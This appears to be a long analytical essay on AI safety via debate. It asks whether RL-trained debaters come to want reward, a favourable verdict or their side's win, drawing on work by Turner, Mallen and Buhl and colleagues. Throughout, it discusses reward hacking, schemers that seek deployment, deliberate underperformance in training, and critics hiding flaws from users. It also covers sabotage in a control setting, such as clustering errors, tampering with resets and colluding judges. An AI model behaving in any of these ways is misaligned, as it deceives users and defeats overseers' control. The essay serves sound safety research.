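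The experiments discussed in *Matt Botvinick on the spontaneous emergence of learning* show something similar on a small scale. A network plays a series of slot-machine games, and in each new game it has to discover which arm pays best. With training, it learns to try the arms and then stick with the best one. It can do this in a new game even if its weights no longer change, because it uses the payoffs it has seen so far in that game. A network with no memory, trained on a machine whose left arm always paid, would learn only to pull left, and would keep doing so if the payoff moved to the right arm.

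One commenter calls this result "extremely basic RL theory". When part of the situation is hidden, a good policy has to depend on what the agent has observed, so it is unsurprising that training finds one. That seems fair, but it doesn't weaken Gwern's case much, because a simple rule has still produced a network that can find payoffs in games it has never played.

However, the parallel with debate is weaker than it looks, because the slot-machine network observes its payoffs, while neither Alice nor Bob in the DeepMind run sees any votes before writing. A planner in either of them would have to predict the verdict. A language model may well be able to do this, since its training data includes a great deal about what people find convincing. But since the planner would work from a predicted verdict and never observe reward during a debate, it is less obvious that it would aim at reward rather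 than at the verdict.

Another critic of *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* is more cautious, conceding that deep learning may not find the policy that earns the most reward. But the critic argues that people design reinforcement-learning algorithms to maximise reward, and that an AI that never learned to pursue long-term consequences might be of little use for a demanding job like defending against other AIs. This last point is weaker for debate, since an advocate only has to think as far ahead as the verdict.

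### What the planner would be aiming at

Even if a strong advocate contains a general procedure for working out how to win, it doesn't necessarily want its side to win. In Shah's summary of Yudkowsky, selection for impressive results produces general planning but "does not constrain the goals" that the plans serve. Yudkowsky objected to some of Shah's wording, but he also said that a system trained hard on a criterion need not represent that criterion internally.

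Taken literally, Shah's phrase is too strong for debate, because training only rules out goals that lead to losing moves during training. An advocate that planned for something unrelated to the verdict would lose, and training would change it. But a goal other than winning could survive if it led to winning moves in training, as the CoinRun agent's apparent goal did until the researchers moved the coin.

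Irving is wary of assuming that trained behaviour will carry over to new situations. He told 80,000 Hours about Sparrow, a DeepMind model from around 2022 that had learned to answer factual questions without saying racist things. When the team also trained it to write poetry, it would write horribly racist poems. This is one story about an old model, but it shows that a model can learn a new skill without applying an old restraint to it. Irving also said that developers are "hard-optimising" models for many of the abilities involved in planning, while it remains unclear whether a model would choose to use them for something disastrous. He was talking about takeover, but the same distinction between having an ability and aiming to use it applies to debate.

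At least three goals would lead an advocate to plan for victory during training:

- It wants reward, the number that the trainer computes from the votes.
- It wants a favourable verdict, in the sense that it wants the judge to declare it the winner.
- It wants its side to win. As a critic, for example, it wants the judge to reject the answer, whether or not anyone declares a winner.

In training, these goals almost always lead to the same critique, because when the judge rejects an answer, the critic's side wins, the critic itself wins, and its reward goes up. The penalties for overlong critiques create a small exception. If a longer critique would win one more vote out of eight, adding 0.125 to the critic's reward, but incur a penalty of 0.2, a critic that wants reward will keep it short, while one that cares only about the verdict or its side will write the longer one.

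The economic theorems assume the third goal, since their advisers care about what the judge does. The advisers get no reward for being declared the winner unless the economist adds one to the model.

### When no reward is at stake

Suppose a user assigns a trained critic to argue against an answer, and the critic finds a real flaw that is hard to explain. The user has an 80% chance of accepting the answer if the critic keeps quiet, and a 40% chance if it explains the flaw. The critic knows that no trainer is scoring the exchange.

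A critic that wants reward has no reason to prefer either outcome. It may still explain the flaw out of habit or because of some other goal. If it thinks there is a 1% chance that someone is scoring it after all, and a win would earn a reward of 1, then explaining the flaw raises its expected reward by

0.01 × (0.6 − 0.2) = 0.004

That is enough if explaining costs nothing, but even a small cost would outweigh it.

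If the user is going to declare a winner under the old rules, a critic that wants a favourable verdict will explain the flaw, because this raises its chance of winning from 20% to 60%. If the user instead says that an adviser wins when she follows its advice, and that advisers may recommend whatever they like, the critic does better by hiding the flaw and recommending that she accept the answer, which gives it an 80% chance of winning. If the user doesn't plan to declare a winner at all, the critic has no reason to explain the flaw or to hide it.

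A critic that wants its side to win will explain the flaw in each of these cases, even if the user decides a week later and never tells anyone her decision.

| What happens after the critic speaks, with no reward | Wants reward | Wants a favourable verdict | Wants its side to win |
|---|---|---|---|
| User declares a winner by assigned side | No motive to explain | Explains the flaw | Explains the flaw |
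| User declares an adviser the winner if she follows its advice | No motive to explain | Recommends the flawed answer | Explains the flaw |
| User decides privately and declares no winner | No motive to explain | No motive to explain | Explains the flaw |

When an adviser wins by having its advice followed, the game is no longer zero-sum, even though the prompt still assigns opposite sides. The proposer and the critic can both recommend the flawed answer, and both win if the user accepts it, so both have an incentive to hide the flaw from her. Beth Barnes, who ran experiments at OpenAI on debates between people, told the podcast AXRP (2021) that an alignment technique should let the overseer use everything the model knows. Here the critic has an incentive to withhold something decisive that it knows.

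Taken at face value, Irving's argument predicts the first of these goals, since he writes about algorithms that adapt to increase *reward*. That goal may be enough when debate is used to train a model that will later answer alone, because reward is at stake whenever the critic is needed. It is a weaker basis for relying on the critic after training, which would require the critic to have learned to care about the side it was assigned.

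The rules of the game could make this more or less likely. In Irving and colleagues' original game, debaters chose their own answers, so an advocate that only wanted to be declared the winner could pick whichever answer the judge would accept most easily. In a proposer–critic game, a critic that endorses an answer loses if the judge agrees. This discourages a general wish for the judge to agree with it, but the critic could instead learn to want the judge to reject answers, or learn that it is rewarded when the judge rejects them.

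Irving has also treated the result of training as an open question. In another comment, Irving describes debate as a shortcut for a computation far too large to run in full. On this view, debate's safety depends on whether the full computation would be safe even if slightly altered, and on whether training for debate produces something equivalent to one of those altered versions.

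## The view that many learned goals fit the same reward

Alex Turner and Geoffrey Irving start from the same update rule but disagree about what it will lead an agent to pursue. Irving thinks a strong enough agent will end up trying to increase reward. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner argues that the rule gives no particular reason to expect this, because the computations it strengthens may have had nothing to do with reward. Turner uses "reward optimizer" to mean an agent that would reliably choose getting the reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting the reward.

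Turner's example is someone eating pizza with friends. The taste triggers reward in the brain, which strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as that the pizza shop is nearby or that it'll be fun to see everyone. If the person had been thinking about how rewarding the pizza would be, that thought would get stronger too, and Turner accepts that people can come to care about reward in this way. But they have to be thinking about reward already, and people on their way to a pizza shop are mostly thinking about other things.

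Similarly, when a critic reasons in private before it writes, a win strengthens the reasoning that led to the critique, whether that was "step four divides by something that could be zero" or "this judge gives in to confident wording". A win would directly reinforce thinking about reward only if the critic was already doing so.

Turner argues, in response to the objection that training selects for models that get a lot of reward, that it selects equally for anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent gets reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then training selects equally for reaching red objects. He adds that the textbook theorems showing that agents learn the highest-reward behaviour assume far more exploration than any real agent would do. Similarly, people who never try drugs don't become addicted to them, however rewarding the drugs might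 be.

In 2023, Turner added a note limiting the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust behaviour directly and don't plan with a separate model of the world. Debate training for language models usually uses these methods. AlphaZero, Gwern's counterexample, is outside the essay's scope because it uses search. Turner also said in 2022 that he hadn't yet analysed what changes when reinforcement learning starts from a pretrained language model, as debate training now does.

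Paul Christiano, a co-author of the 2018 debate paper, objected in the comments. He argued that once a system understands the world well, choosing actions it expects to lead to reward will tend to outperform trying to complete the task, so training will tend to select for systems that do this. Another commenter added that a model trained on human feedback can almost always do slightly better by working out what will make the human give it the highest reward. In debate, the judge is fallible and being right is never quite the same as winning votes, so these arguments give good reason to doubt that an advocate will keep aiming only at the truth. But they don't show that the advocate will aim at reward, because aiming to win the verdict earns almost exactly as much of it.

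### Reward hacking as evidence

By 2025, language models were often exploiting flaws in the tests that scored them, and people asked Turner whether this refuted his view. He replied in December 2025 that "reward hacking" covers two different behaviours. In specification gaming, the model finds an unintended way to score well, such as hard-coding the answers to a set of tests. In reward optimization, it tries to raise the reward number for its own sake, for example by overwriting the code that computes it.

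Turner thinks the observed cases are almost all specification gaming. In an Anthropic experiment that tried to lead Claude gradually into editing its own reward function, Claude did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials. On this view, a critic that wins votes by using capital letters is gaming the judge, which is not evidence that it cares about the reward.

Turner now considers reward optimization more likely than he used to. In 2022 he reasoned that an agent would develop other goals before it had any idea what reward was. But a language model has read about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so training can strengthen thoughts about it from the start. The model may also have picked up the stereotype that clever AIs chase reward. Turner still predicts that ordinary training won't produce reward optimization. To prove him wrong, a published result would have to show a model that, after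 standard training, picks reward over finishing the task more than 70% of the time across varied tasks and also tries to influence the reward signal itself.

Højmark, Scheurer and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested something close to part of this. They took checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 model and used invented documents to change what the model believed about its grader. In one task, the model had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and finishing the job. A late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewarded finishing, and 9% of the time when they described one that rewarded honesty. A companion post by Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), reports that the model's tendency to side with the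 grader grew over the run, while its preferences among other authorities changed much less. These checkpoints had had no safety training.

In another of their examples, a user asked for a random odd number, and a stray block of text described a grader that rewarded even ones. The model answered 4. This looks a lot like seeking reward without completing the task, but the model didn't tamper with anything, so the example wouldn't settle Turner's prediction. Højmark and colleagues also count a model as reward-seeking whether it values the grader's approval for its own sake or wants it to protect some other goal. Their results make reward-seeking hard to dismiss in heavily trained models, but don't show why the models seek reward.

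### Selection by consequences

In December 2025, Alex Mallen of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research proposed a way to compare such explanations in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*. Some people expect AIs to pursue reward, some expect a collection of reinforced habits, and some expect an almost arbitrary long-term goal. Mallen noticed that people justify all three views in the same way, by arguing that an AI of the kind they describe would do well in training.

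Mallen's model is built from cognitive patterns, which are computations inside the AI that affect what it does. A pattern's influence is how differently the AI would act without it, and training selects a pattern by increasing its influence. A motivation is a pattern that favours actions the AI expects to lead to some result, which makes it much the same as a learned goal. Mallen uses the term only to predict behaviour and doesn't claim that anything inside the network is structured like a desire.

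To predict which patterns will gain influence, Mallen draws a causal graph of the consequences of the AI's actions. One possible consequence is that the pattern behind those actions still has influence when people start using the AI. Training selects patterns that tend to bring this about.

A goal can lead to reward indirectly. For example, a coding agent might want the log files to show a high reward. If it can only achieve this by passing tests, training strengthens the goal. But if it can edit the logs without changing the reward that training uses, doing so won't strengthen the goal. So how much training strengthens a goal can depend on the ways the agent has of achieving it.

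Mallen identifies three families of motivation that could earn the highest possible reward:

- Fitness-seekers aim at their own influence in deployment, or at something that leads closely to it, such as reward.
- Schemers aim at something that their influence would let them achieve. An AI that wants the world to contain more paperclips in the long run has a reason to get deployed, and therefore a reason to score well.
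- Kludges are bundles of narrower aims, such as passing a certain kind of test or flattering a certain reward model, which together add up to high-reward behaviour.

An AI that perfectly pursued any of these would behave the same way during training. Which one emerges then depends on what Mallen calls implicit priors, which include how simple a pattern is, how quickly the AI can act on it, and how likely pretraining has already made it. Mallen compares this loosely to Bayesian inference, in which the hypothesis that the evidence favours most can still end up less likely than one that started out much more likely. If pretraining made a helpful disposition 60 times as likely as reward-seeking, and training then favoured reward-seeking by a factor of ten, helpfulness would still be six times as likely.

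The motivation that developers intend usually isn't among those that earn the most reward, because the reward rule is flawed and an AI can earn more by exploiting the flaws. Mallen thinks many current models finish training without ever trying some of the hacks that would have increased their reward, so the intended motivation may survive anyway.

### The path from argument to influence

Mallen doesn't discuss debate, but the graph is easy to adapt. For a critic, the main path would be

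argument → judge's opinion of the answer → verdict → reward → influence in deployment → later consequences

Reward is less closely tied to influence than it seems. The update only compares attempts at the same turn, so a critique needn't beat the proposer to be reinforced. If four critiques win 0, 0, 0 and 2 of the eight votes, the last one loses the debate badly but still gets a push of 0.25 − 0.0625 = 0.1875. If all four win every vote, none gets any push. A follow-up from January 2026, Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, mentions the possibility of a model that wants to score better than other attempts on the same input and would sabotage them if it could. That model would also be in a zero-sum contest, but with the other attempts rather than with its opponent in the debate.

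Whether a learned pattern affects the model's behavior in deployment also depends on how people use the model. Training can strengthen a pattern that works only in the critic role, and if people keep only the proposer, that pattern will have no influence in deployment.

### Goals that end with the judge

Persuasiveness belongs to the first arrow, and it helps with almost any goal further along the path. Training will therefore strengthen it whatever the advocate wants, and pretraining has already supplied much of it. An advocate could also come to value persuasion for itself. But a critic that enjoyed changing minds would do badly when the judge already doubted the answer, because it could only change her mind by persuading her to accept it. This makes persuasiveness more plausible as a skill than as a goal.

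A wish to please the judge concerns her opinion of the text, which is separate from her opinion of the answer. The difference hardly matters for a proposer, because the judge usually accepts a solution she likes. But a critic has a problem when the judge seems to expect the answer to be right, because an agreeable critique then loses votes that a blunt one would have won. A critic that still wants to please has to learn that this judge rewards bluntness.

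Pretraining may make this goal easy to acquire. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes research on features inside a language model that are active when people in its training text are being sycophantic. When researchers activated these features, the assistant became sycophantic too.

Wanting to be right earns less as soon as the judge is fallible. Say 70% of the proposer's solutions are correct. A critic gets 80% of the votes for exposing a real flaw, 10% for endorsing a correct solution, and 30% for inventing a doubt about one. A critic that only wants to be right, and finds every flaw, then averages

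0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.31

while one that always argues for rejection averages

0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.45

The gap has no effect if the critic never invents a doubt, because four honest endorsements earn about the same reward and the update has nothing better to compare them with. But a critic that invents a doubt 1% of the time will do so in about 4% of groups of four, and the update will reinforce each of those doubts by about 0.15. Over many thousands of problems, invented doubts would probably replace honest endorsements. Pretraining text includes many examples of careful, truthful people, which might slow this change, but it didn't prevent it in the DeepMind run.

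An advocate that wants its side to win loses almost no reward in a debate, because the verdict determines the reward apart from penalties for length and format. A language model can also draw on the lawyers, campaigners and competitive debaters in its pretraining data. Wanting its side to win is slightly more complex than a goal that applies everywhere, since the goal has to change sides with the prompt and do nothing when there are no sides. Mallen's model allows goals to depend on context in this way, though. One of Mallen's examples is an Anthropic model that cared about reward hacking when coding but behaved well in chat.

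It is harder to predict exactly what such an advocate would want. In an online discussion of debate, one skeptic of the method argued that training would make a model value some aspect of winning, and that the aspect would be at least somewhat random. A model trained as the critic might come to care more about the proposer's case collapsing than about the verdict.

### A helpful character playing a part

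An advocate may simply be doing what the prompt asks, which earns high reward as long as the prompt asks for whatever wins. Marks and colleagues observe that a child praised for bullying learns to be a bully, while a child praised for playing a bully in a school play learns to act.

Marks and colleagues use this comparison to explain a technique called inoculation prompting. Training a model to write insecure code can make it behave badly in unrelated ways, such as expressing a desire to harm people. The same training doesn't have this effect when the prompts explicitly ask for insecure code. In their account, the model learns to be the sort of character that its training examples suggest, and the request makes writing bad code a sign of obedience rather than malice.

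If this is right, the wording of the critic's prompt matters a great deal. If the prompt asks for the strongest case against a solution, whether or not the solution is correct, a helpful character could attack every solution in good faith and lose hardly any reward. If the prompt instead asks the critic to confirm correct solutions, the helpful character gets a reward of only 0.31 in the example above, while a less obedient one gets 0.45, so training pushes against the helpful character.

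This pressure needn't produce a wish to win. Redwood Research describes a model that still thinks of itself as a helpful assistant but believes that users want whatever earns reward. As a critic, it would attack correct solutions because it thought the user wanted it to. It would look much like a reward-seeker, but someone might be able to talk it out of the mistake.

The helpful character probably gets the most support from pretraining of all the candidates. Marks and colleagues argue that adapting a character the model can already simulate is a simpler way to fit later training than building a new agent. They compare this to evolution reusing the same forelimb bones in different vertebrates.

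Marks and colleagues are less sure how long this will last. Neural networks have learned to play superhuman chess and Go without human examples, so they had no human characters to adapt. Much more training after pretraining could also allow language models to develop goals that don't belong to a character. Marks and colleagues hadn't noticed their model becoming less useful during 2025, when training after pretraining grew a lot, but they think it could happen.

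### Goals beyond the verdict

Reward-seeking fits training even better than a wish to win. A reward-seeker takes the length penalties into account, and it has a reason to do well at every other task in training. Reward-seeking is also simple, because one aim covers every situation. But it is slower than following a habit that already works, because the model has to work out what the trainer rewards.

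An advocate could have an unrelated long-term aim and seek reward as a means to that aim, which would make it a schemer in Mallen's sense. It would earn less reward if it chose another way to advance its aim, or if it mistook training for deployment and stopped seeking reward.

The usual argument for expecting aims like this is that a vast number of long-term goals would give a model reason to play well, while far fewer goals involve seeking reward or influence for its own sake. One of Mallen's readers objected that counting possible goals is not an argument without some account of which ones neural networks tend to learn.

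There is also an argument against scheming. A schemer must be able to work out whether winning serves its aim. If the answer in training is always to win, this ability never makes a difference. Redwood Research thinks the model might then gradually lose it and just seek reward or influence.

When a solution contains a flaw that the judge can understand, nearly all these goals lead to the same critique. They lead to different critiques when the solution is correct, when the judge has a visible preference, or when the penalties for winning an extra vote outweigh the reward for it. But in each of those cases, training favours whichever critique gets more reward, regardless of the goal behind it. So the longer training goes on, the less we can learn from the training record about what the critic wants. A half-trained critic that still endorses some correct solutions is more informative than a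 fully trained one that attacks them all.

### Whether varied training favours general goals

Mallen doubts that an advanced AI's motivations will be very piecemeal. When training introduces a new kind of task, a bundle of narrow aims may include none that fits it, even though the AI knows what would earn reward. Training will then strengthen a more general motive that does fit. Mallen compares this to pretraining, in which language models learn general patterns more than they memorise particular texts. One reader replied that models do memorise some texts, and that larger models apparently memorise a larger share.

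Turner raised a version of this point in 2022, noting that a broad curriculum might strengthen thinking about reward because tasks as different as solving mazes and writing sonnets would all reinforce it, while each particular skill would be reinforced only by its own task. He added that such training selects equally strongly for simply doing the rewarded activities.

*Physics of RL* (2026) turns the idea into a toy model. Each attempt at a task uses either reasoning about reward (reward-seeking) or a local skill. Whichever approach does better becomes more common, both improve with use, and improvements partly carry over between tasks. In simulations, the more kinds of task there are, the rarer reward-seeking can be at the start and still win. The boundary between winning and losing is roughly a straight line on a plot with logarithmic scales, so the number of kinds of task needed grows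 roughly as a power of reward-seeking's initial rarity. If the exponent were one half, for example, reward-seeking that started out 100 times rarer would need ten times as many kinds of task to win.

The result holds only if reward-seeking gives an advantage on average and carries over between tasks at least as well as the local skills do. The model also assumes that getting better at a task through local skills doesn't help with doing it through reward-seeking, or vice versa, which the post acknowledges is probably pretty unrealistic. A critic that has learned to spot algebra mistakes, for example, will presumably still spot them if it starts thinking about reward.

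How this applies to debate depends on whether the judges and subjects vary during training. Mallen concedes that if developers use only a few reward functions, a set of motives, one for each function, could be enough to earn high reward. In debate with a single fixed judge, as in the DeepMind run, the motive "write what this judge votes for" might be enough. Varying the judges and subjects would favour a desire to win the verdict itself.

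When training mixes debates with coding, chat and problems that have an answer key, a model's desire for its side to win is useful only in the debates. A desire for reward, a helpful character or a long-term aim would be useful in all of the tasks. So varying the debates should make a model more likely to learn the desire to win, but adding other kinds of task may favour these alternatives. Irving's argument also relies on varied training, and a developer who wants a reliable opponent can't assume that more variety always helps.

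### What the model leaves out

Mallen concedes that the order in which an AI learns things could matter more than the graph reflects. An AI that gets caught trying a hack a few times early in training may never try the subtler version that would have worked. This objection applies to the estimate that honest endorsement would be replaced. If the judge saw through a critic's first, clumsy invented doubts, the critic might stop inventing them before it got good at it.

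Developers also select models in ways that the reward doesn't capture. In debate training, a developer might use an answer key to decide which version to keep, which would give accurate proposers an advantage beyond any reward they earn from the verdict. Mallen warns that although selecting models through testing can remove those that openly chase reward, it may also favour those that want to reach deployment and know how to look good.

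The model's largest omission is reflection. It treats motivations as the product of selection on behaviour, and has little room for an AI that thinks about what it wants and changes its mind. Mallen said in 2026 that this should have been clearer from the start, and that reflection and deliberation might turn out to be the main cause of AI motivations. Similarly, much of what people want comes from their culture, and natural selection on behaviour doesn't explain it.

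Redwood Research gives two reasons to expect that goals such as reward-seeking won't survive much reflection. A concept like "reward" is hard to apply in many situations a powerful AI might consider. And if an AI has even a weak long-term goal alongside its short-term ones, it has more reason to preserve the long-term goal, which may eventually override the others.

A wish for its side to win looks vulnerable for both reasons. It doesn't apply when there are no sides, and it gives the advocate no lasting goal, since the advocate may want an answer accepted in one debate and rejected in the next. An advocate that thought about this might decide that arguing is just its job, as many barristers do, and keep doing it well. It might also decide that it had never cared which side won.

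## The view that debate works without advocates who want to win

Some defenders of debate would accept advocates that don't care which side wins. The commenter who answered Turner in the discussion of *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* saw debate simply as a way to train an AI too capable for people to judge its work directly.

On this view, debate is meant to make the judge's votes more accurate. Turner could accept this, since he describes reward as a tool for controlling how strongly training updates a network. More accurate votes would improve those updates whether or not the network wants to win.

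### A critic that corrects the reward

Suppose Alice writes four solutions to one problem, two of them right and two containing a subtle mistake. Without a critic, the judge misses the mistake, so every solution gets six of the eight votes and earns 0.75, and the update doesn't favour any of them. If a critic attacks all four, the right solutions drop to four votes because the attack makes the judge a little less sure, and the wrong ones drop to two because the critic points to the actual mistake. The average reward is now 0.375. Each right solution earns 0.125 more than that and each wrong one 0.125 less, so the update favours the right ones.

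This critic was misleading half the time, and the judge came to doubt correct work more than before. Training still improved Alice, because wrong solutions lost more votes to the attacks than right ones did. If the critic had only blustered and every solution had dropped to three votes, the votes would have given Alice no training signal. So the critic's attacks have to hurt wrong answers more than right ones, but its reason for attacking doesn't matter. It could want to win, want reward, be obeying the prompt or check every step out of habit.

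The critic's own updates tend to keep it finding mistakes, so the economists' theorems can be applied to debate without assuming that the debaters want to win. Advisers in the economists' models stay at an equilibrium because each wants a higher payoff. In debate training, the payoff can be the reward, and the updates can keep the strategies at an equilibrium. Similarly, natural selection keeps births close to half male and half female in many species, although no animal aims for that ratio.

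In another online exchange, a sceptic thought debate required giving a debater the goal of finding the truth. A defender of the method similarly replied that the theorems assume sufficiently capable models, and don't assume that anyone can give them a goal. But the defender conceded that reinforcement learning in practice clearly diverges from equilibrium behaviour, and that the theorems often show only that honesty is always *a* winning move. If a lie wins just as often, training does not favour honesty over it.

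If people keep only the proposer after training, the critic's goals no longer matter. A team that trained a proposer and a critic on competition mathematics in 2026 has this use in mind, so it judges success mainly by whether the proposals improve. The team suggests that the rules may not even need to encourage the critic to be honest.

In place of the critic's motive, this view relies on the assumption that Alice, who learned to answer correctly under attack, will keep doing so when nobody attacks her answers. If she answers correctly only because a critic might expose wrong answers, she may behave differently once she can tell there is no critic.

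### Debate under pessimistic assumptions

Greenblatt, who works at Redwood Research, defended debate without assuming that the models' motives would be good. In the discussion of Turner's post, he asked about AIs trained on rich tasks for so long that they learn to pursue outcomes in many different circumstances. He often imagines using debate for AI control, an approach in which developers assume the worst about an AI's motives and try to make it unable to cause a catastrophe.

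Greenblatt thought debate could apply to any kind of misalignment whose harm builds up over many actions that people can assess independently. If an AI writes a thousand pieces of code and quietly weakens fifty of them, a critic that exposes forty-five has prevented most of the damage. The same critic is much less useful if any one of the fifty would be enough to cause a disaster.

He noted that under the most pessimistic assumptions, developers also have to worry that a model will avoid some of its best strategies during training to keep training from strengthening them. He still found it plausible that debate would add considerable value.

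He also described a milder assumption, under which AIs may be seriously misaligned but don't necessarily prefer colluding with each other to working with people, for example because people pay them. Debate is easier to defend under this assumption, but the defense again depends on the AIs' motives, because payment only influences an AI that wants it. The AIs would then resemble Dewatripont and Tirole's advocates, who look for evidence because they expect a wage.

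### A safety case that doesn't mention motives

Buhl and colleagues develop the position in much more detail. Their 2025 paper sketches a safety case, which sets out the reasons and evidence for believing that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. Much of the evidence is hypothetical, and they don't think current techniques could support a strong safety case.

In Buhl and colleagues' scenario, an AI company uses a slightly superhuman model for its own AI research. One copy answers developers' questions and can't run code. Another works in an offline datacentre for about 12 hours at a time, doing work that would take people one to two weeks. It sends back something like a research paper, and the developers then reset the datacentre. Buhl and colleagues look most closely at the danger of sabotage, such as faked experimental data.

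The developers would have to defend four claims:

1. Training has taught the model to play the debate game well.
2. A model that plays the game well gives correct answers in all but a small fraction of cases.
3. Its error rate won't rise much during deployment.
4. The setting can tolerate errors at that rate.

None of these is about what the model wants. Buhl and colleagues do call the model "honest", but they define honesty as outputting correct answers. In the forum version of the paper, they distinguish outer alignment, which here means rewarding the behaviour developers want, from inner alignment, which concerns whether the model learns to pursue it. Debate is meant to provide outer alignment, given good human judgement and some other conditions. They argue that continued training then provides enough inner alignment, as long as a few mistakes can't do much harm.

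The first claim means that training has come close to an equilibrium of the game. A plateau in rewards is some evidence of this, but it could also occur because the model never tried better strategies, whether by accident or on purpose. Buhl and colleagues call this a major gap. They still expect that detecting whether a model is forgoing reward will be easier than detecting scheming, which is hard even to define.

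For the second claim, they imagine a procedure far too large to run, in which a judge considers every path through the full tree of arguments. Developers would have to prove that well-played debate gives nearly the same answers as this procedure, then argue that the procedure is nearly always right. To support that argument in mathematics, for instance, developers could compare human verdicts with known answers.

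Random mistakes by the judge should average out over training, but a consistent bias won't. The procedure could also fail even with perfect judges. Some truths may have no step-by-step argument behind them, as when an experienced researcher senses which experiment is worth running. A debater could also defend a false claim by using a term in different senses in different branches of the argument, if no judge compares the branches.

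On this view, the debaters don't have to want to win, but developers need some assurance that the judge won't help the debaters cheat. Buhl and colleagues have a model simulate human verdicts, and they worry that it might deliberately misrepresent those verdicts, perhaps in collusion with the model it is judging. They suggest testing whether the judge is capable of this, but admit that the test may not work for a very capable judge.

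### Continued training as a substitute for a lasting motive

A model that has learned to play well may stop doing so in deployment, either because it meets new situations or because it was only behaving well to get through training. Buhl and colleagues propose to keep training it. Developers would use debate to evaluate every answer and action, and retrain the model every k steps with the same reward rule. Since training continues throughout deployment, the critic doesn't need a motive that outlasts it.

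The sketch includes a bound on how much this arrangement can lose compared with an aligned system. Let ρ be the most that a single bad decision can cost, T the number of decisions, and ε′ the fraction of errors that remain even when the model plays well. Up to a constant factor, the total loss is at most

ρk√T + ρε′T

If ρ = 1, k = 10 and ε′ = 0.01, and we ignore the constant, then after 10,000 decisions the first term is 1,000 and the second is 100, or 0.1 and 0.01 per decision. After a million decisions, each term is 10,000, or 0.01 per decision. The loss per decision from having to adapt to deployment shrinks over time, but the loss per decision from errors that the reward doesn't correct stays the same. Both terms are also proportional to ρ, so the bound is not very reassuring if one decision can cause a disaster.

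The fourth claim is about the remaining errors. Nobody knows in advance where the judge will fail, so Buhl and colleagues assume that each error does as much harm as a highly competent saboteur could do with it. This is close to Greenblatt's pessimistic assumption. The argument then depends on how many bad actions successful sabotage would require, which they call Z.

Suppose a run in the datacentre involves 1,000 actions, the error rate is 0.5%, and Z is 20. The average run contains five errors. If errors are independent, the chance of 20 or more in one run is less than one in a million. But a saboteur would want to cluster them. If it made 20 errors in one run out of every four and none in the other three, the average would still be five, so the average alone can't rule out sabotage in a quarter of all runs. Buhl and colleagues propose to support this part of the case by calculating the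 expected number of bad actions, but the developers would also need a limit on how much errors can cluster. How much they cluster depends partly on whether the model is trying to cluster them.

Resetting the datacentre should make it harder for the agent to spread sabotage over several runs. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that the agent might interfere with the reset, and that separate runs might coordinate without communicating because they all use the same model.

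For a stricter check of the finished paper, the developers train a version of the model to answer questions such as whether the paper contains untrue claims. They then hold several debates and use the paper only if it passes every one. If each of five debates had an independent 20% chance of passing a false paper, the paper would pass all five about 0.03% of the time. But if the debates miss the same errors, as they may when the same model conducts them all, the chance could be as high as 20%.

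*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises work on alignment safety cases for paying too little attention to hazards throughout a system's life, which safety cases in established safety-critical industries are meant to address. Continued training answers part of this criticism, since it lasts as long as the system is in use, but it also changes the system that the safety case describes. Buhl and colleagues note that retraining could make the model more capable, so that it needs fewer actions to carry out sabotage. If Z fell from 20 to 5 in the example, an average run would contain enough errors for sabotage, and a safety case written at launch would be badly out of date.

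In a reply to a reader, a team member called the claim about low stakes the weakest part of the sketch. The model might persuade staff to relax the rules, or interfere with the retraining inside its own datacentre.

Continued training can therefore take the place of a lasting wish to win only if debates keep covering everything the model does, the judge's votes keep updating the model, and no error between updates is disastrous. These conditions are demanding, but developers can check at least some of them without knowing what the model wants. For example, they can confirm that retraining took place and used the right reward rule.

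### Two advisers with fixed weights

Someone who consults two models after training usually can't count on any of this. Suppose a hospital manager is deciding whether to buy a diagnostic system, and asks one model to argue for it and another to argue against it. Neither model's weights will change, and nobody will score the exchange. If the model arguing against the system leaves out a serious flaw, the manager may buy it.

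Beth Barnes told AXRP that a transcript in which one debater seems to win is evidence for that debater's answer only if the opponent raised all the relevant criticisms. The manager can't tell from the transcript whether the opponent did.

The argument that training only needs the right behaviour doesn't help her much, because it is about what the critic did while votes were still updating it. She has to assume that the critic will keep looking for flaws and reporting them after the updates stop. It could do so because it wants its side to win, or because it wants to be helpful or to get things right.

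A habit could also be enough, since a critic that has always checked every step of a calculation may well keep doing so. But habit is less dependable when the flaw is unlike any in training, such as a diagnostic system that works well in general but badly on this hospital's scanners. To find that flaw, the critic has to think of asking about the scanners, and a critic with a reason to look for problems is more likely to do so.

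If the hospital made hundreds of small purchases a year, it could have experts review a sample and retrain the advisers on the results. That would restore some of the pressure, but the experts would have to find the flaws that the critic missed. Retraining would come too late to help with a single large purchase.

Buhl and colleagues accept that their argument fails when a few errors can cause great harm. The claim that the setting tolerates errors is then false by definition, and retraining can no longer keep the error rate down. One of their ideas is to apply something like continued training to actions the model is considering, before it takes any of them. They think this might control the error rate, but it wouldn't fully solve the problem because one remaining error could still be disastrous.

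They also suggest that if a theorem showed that a model rarely makes errors, people should in practice give significant weight to the possibility that the model is aligned with their intentions, or at least not egregiously misaligned. This may be reasonable, but they infer the model's motives from its training record, which many different motives could produce.

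## What language models learned when they were trained to win debates

Only a few teams have trained language models to win debates, mostly to find out whether this would improve the judge's verdicts or the proposer's answers. None set out to learn what the advocates want, but they describe how the advocates' arguments changed during training, and some of those changes are evidence against the advocates having particular goals.

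### Self-play on reading comprehension

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained a small Llama 3 model (8 billion parameters) to debate multiple-choice questions about short stories. One copy defended the right answer and another defended the most tempting wrong one. The judge, a fine-tuned version of GPT-4 Turbo, saw only the passages of the story that the debaters quoted.

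The model first learned from transcripts of debates by people and by GPT-4, so it could already argue for an assigned answer before it had earned any reward for winning. It then debated itself. Each time the side in training had to speak, the researchers sampled two speeches, played out the rest of the debate after each, and scored each speech by the judge's average final confidence in that side. If the scores were r₀ and r₁, training pushed the model towards preferring the first speech with probability

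σ(7(r₀ − r₁))

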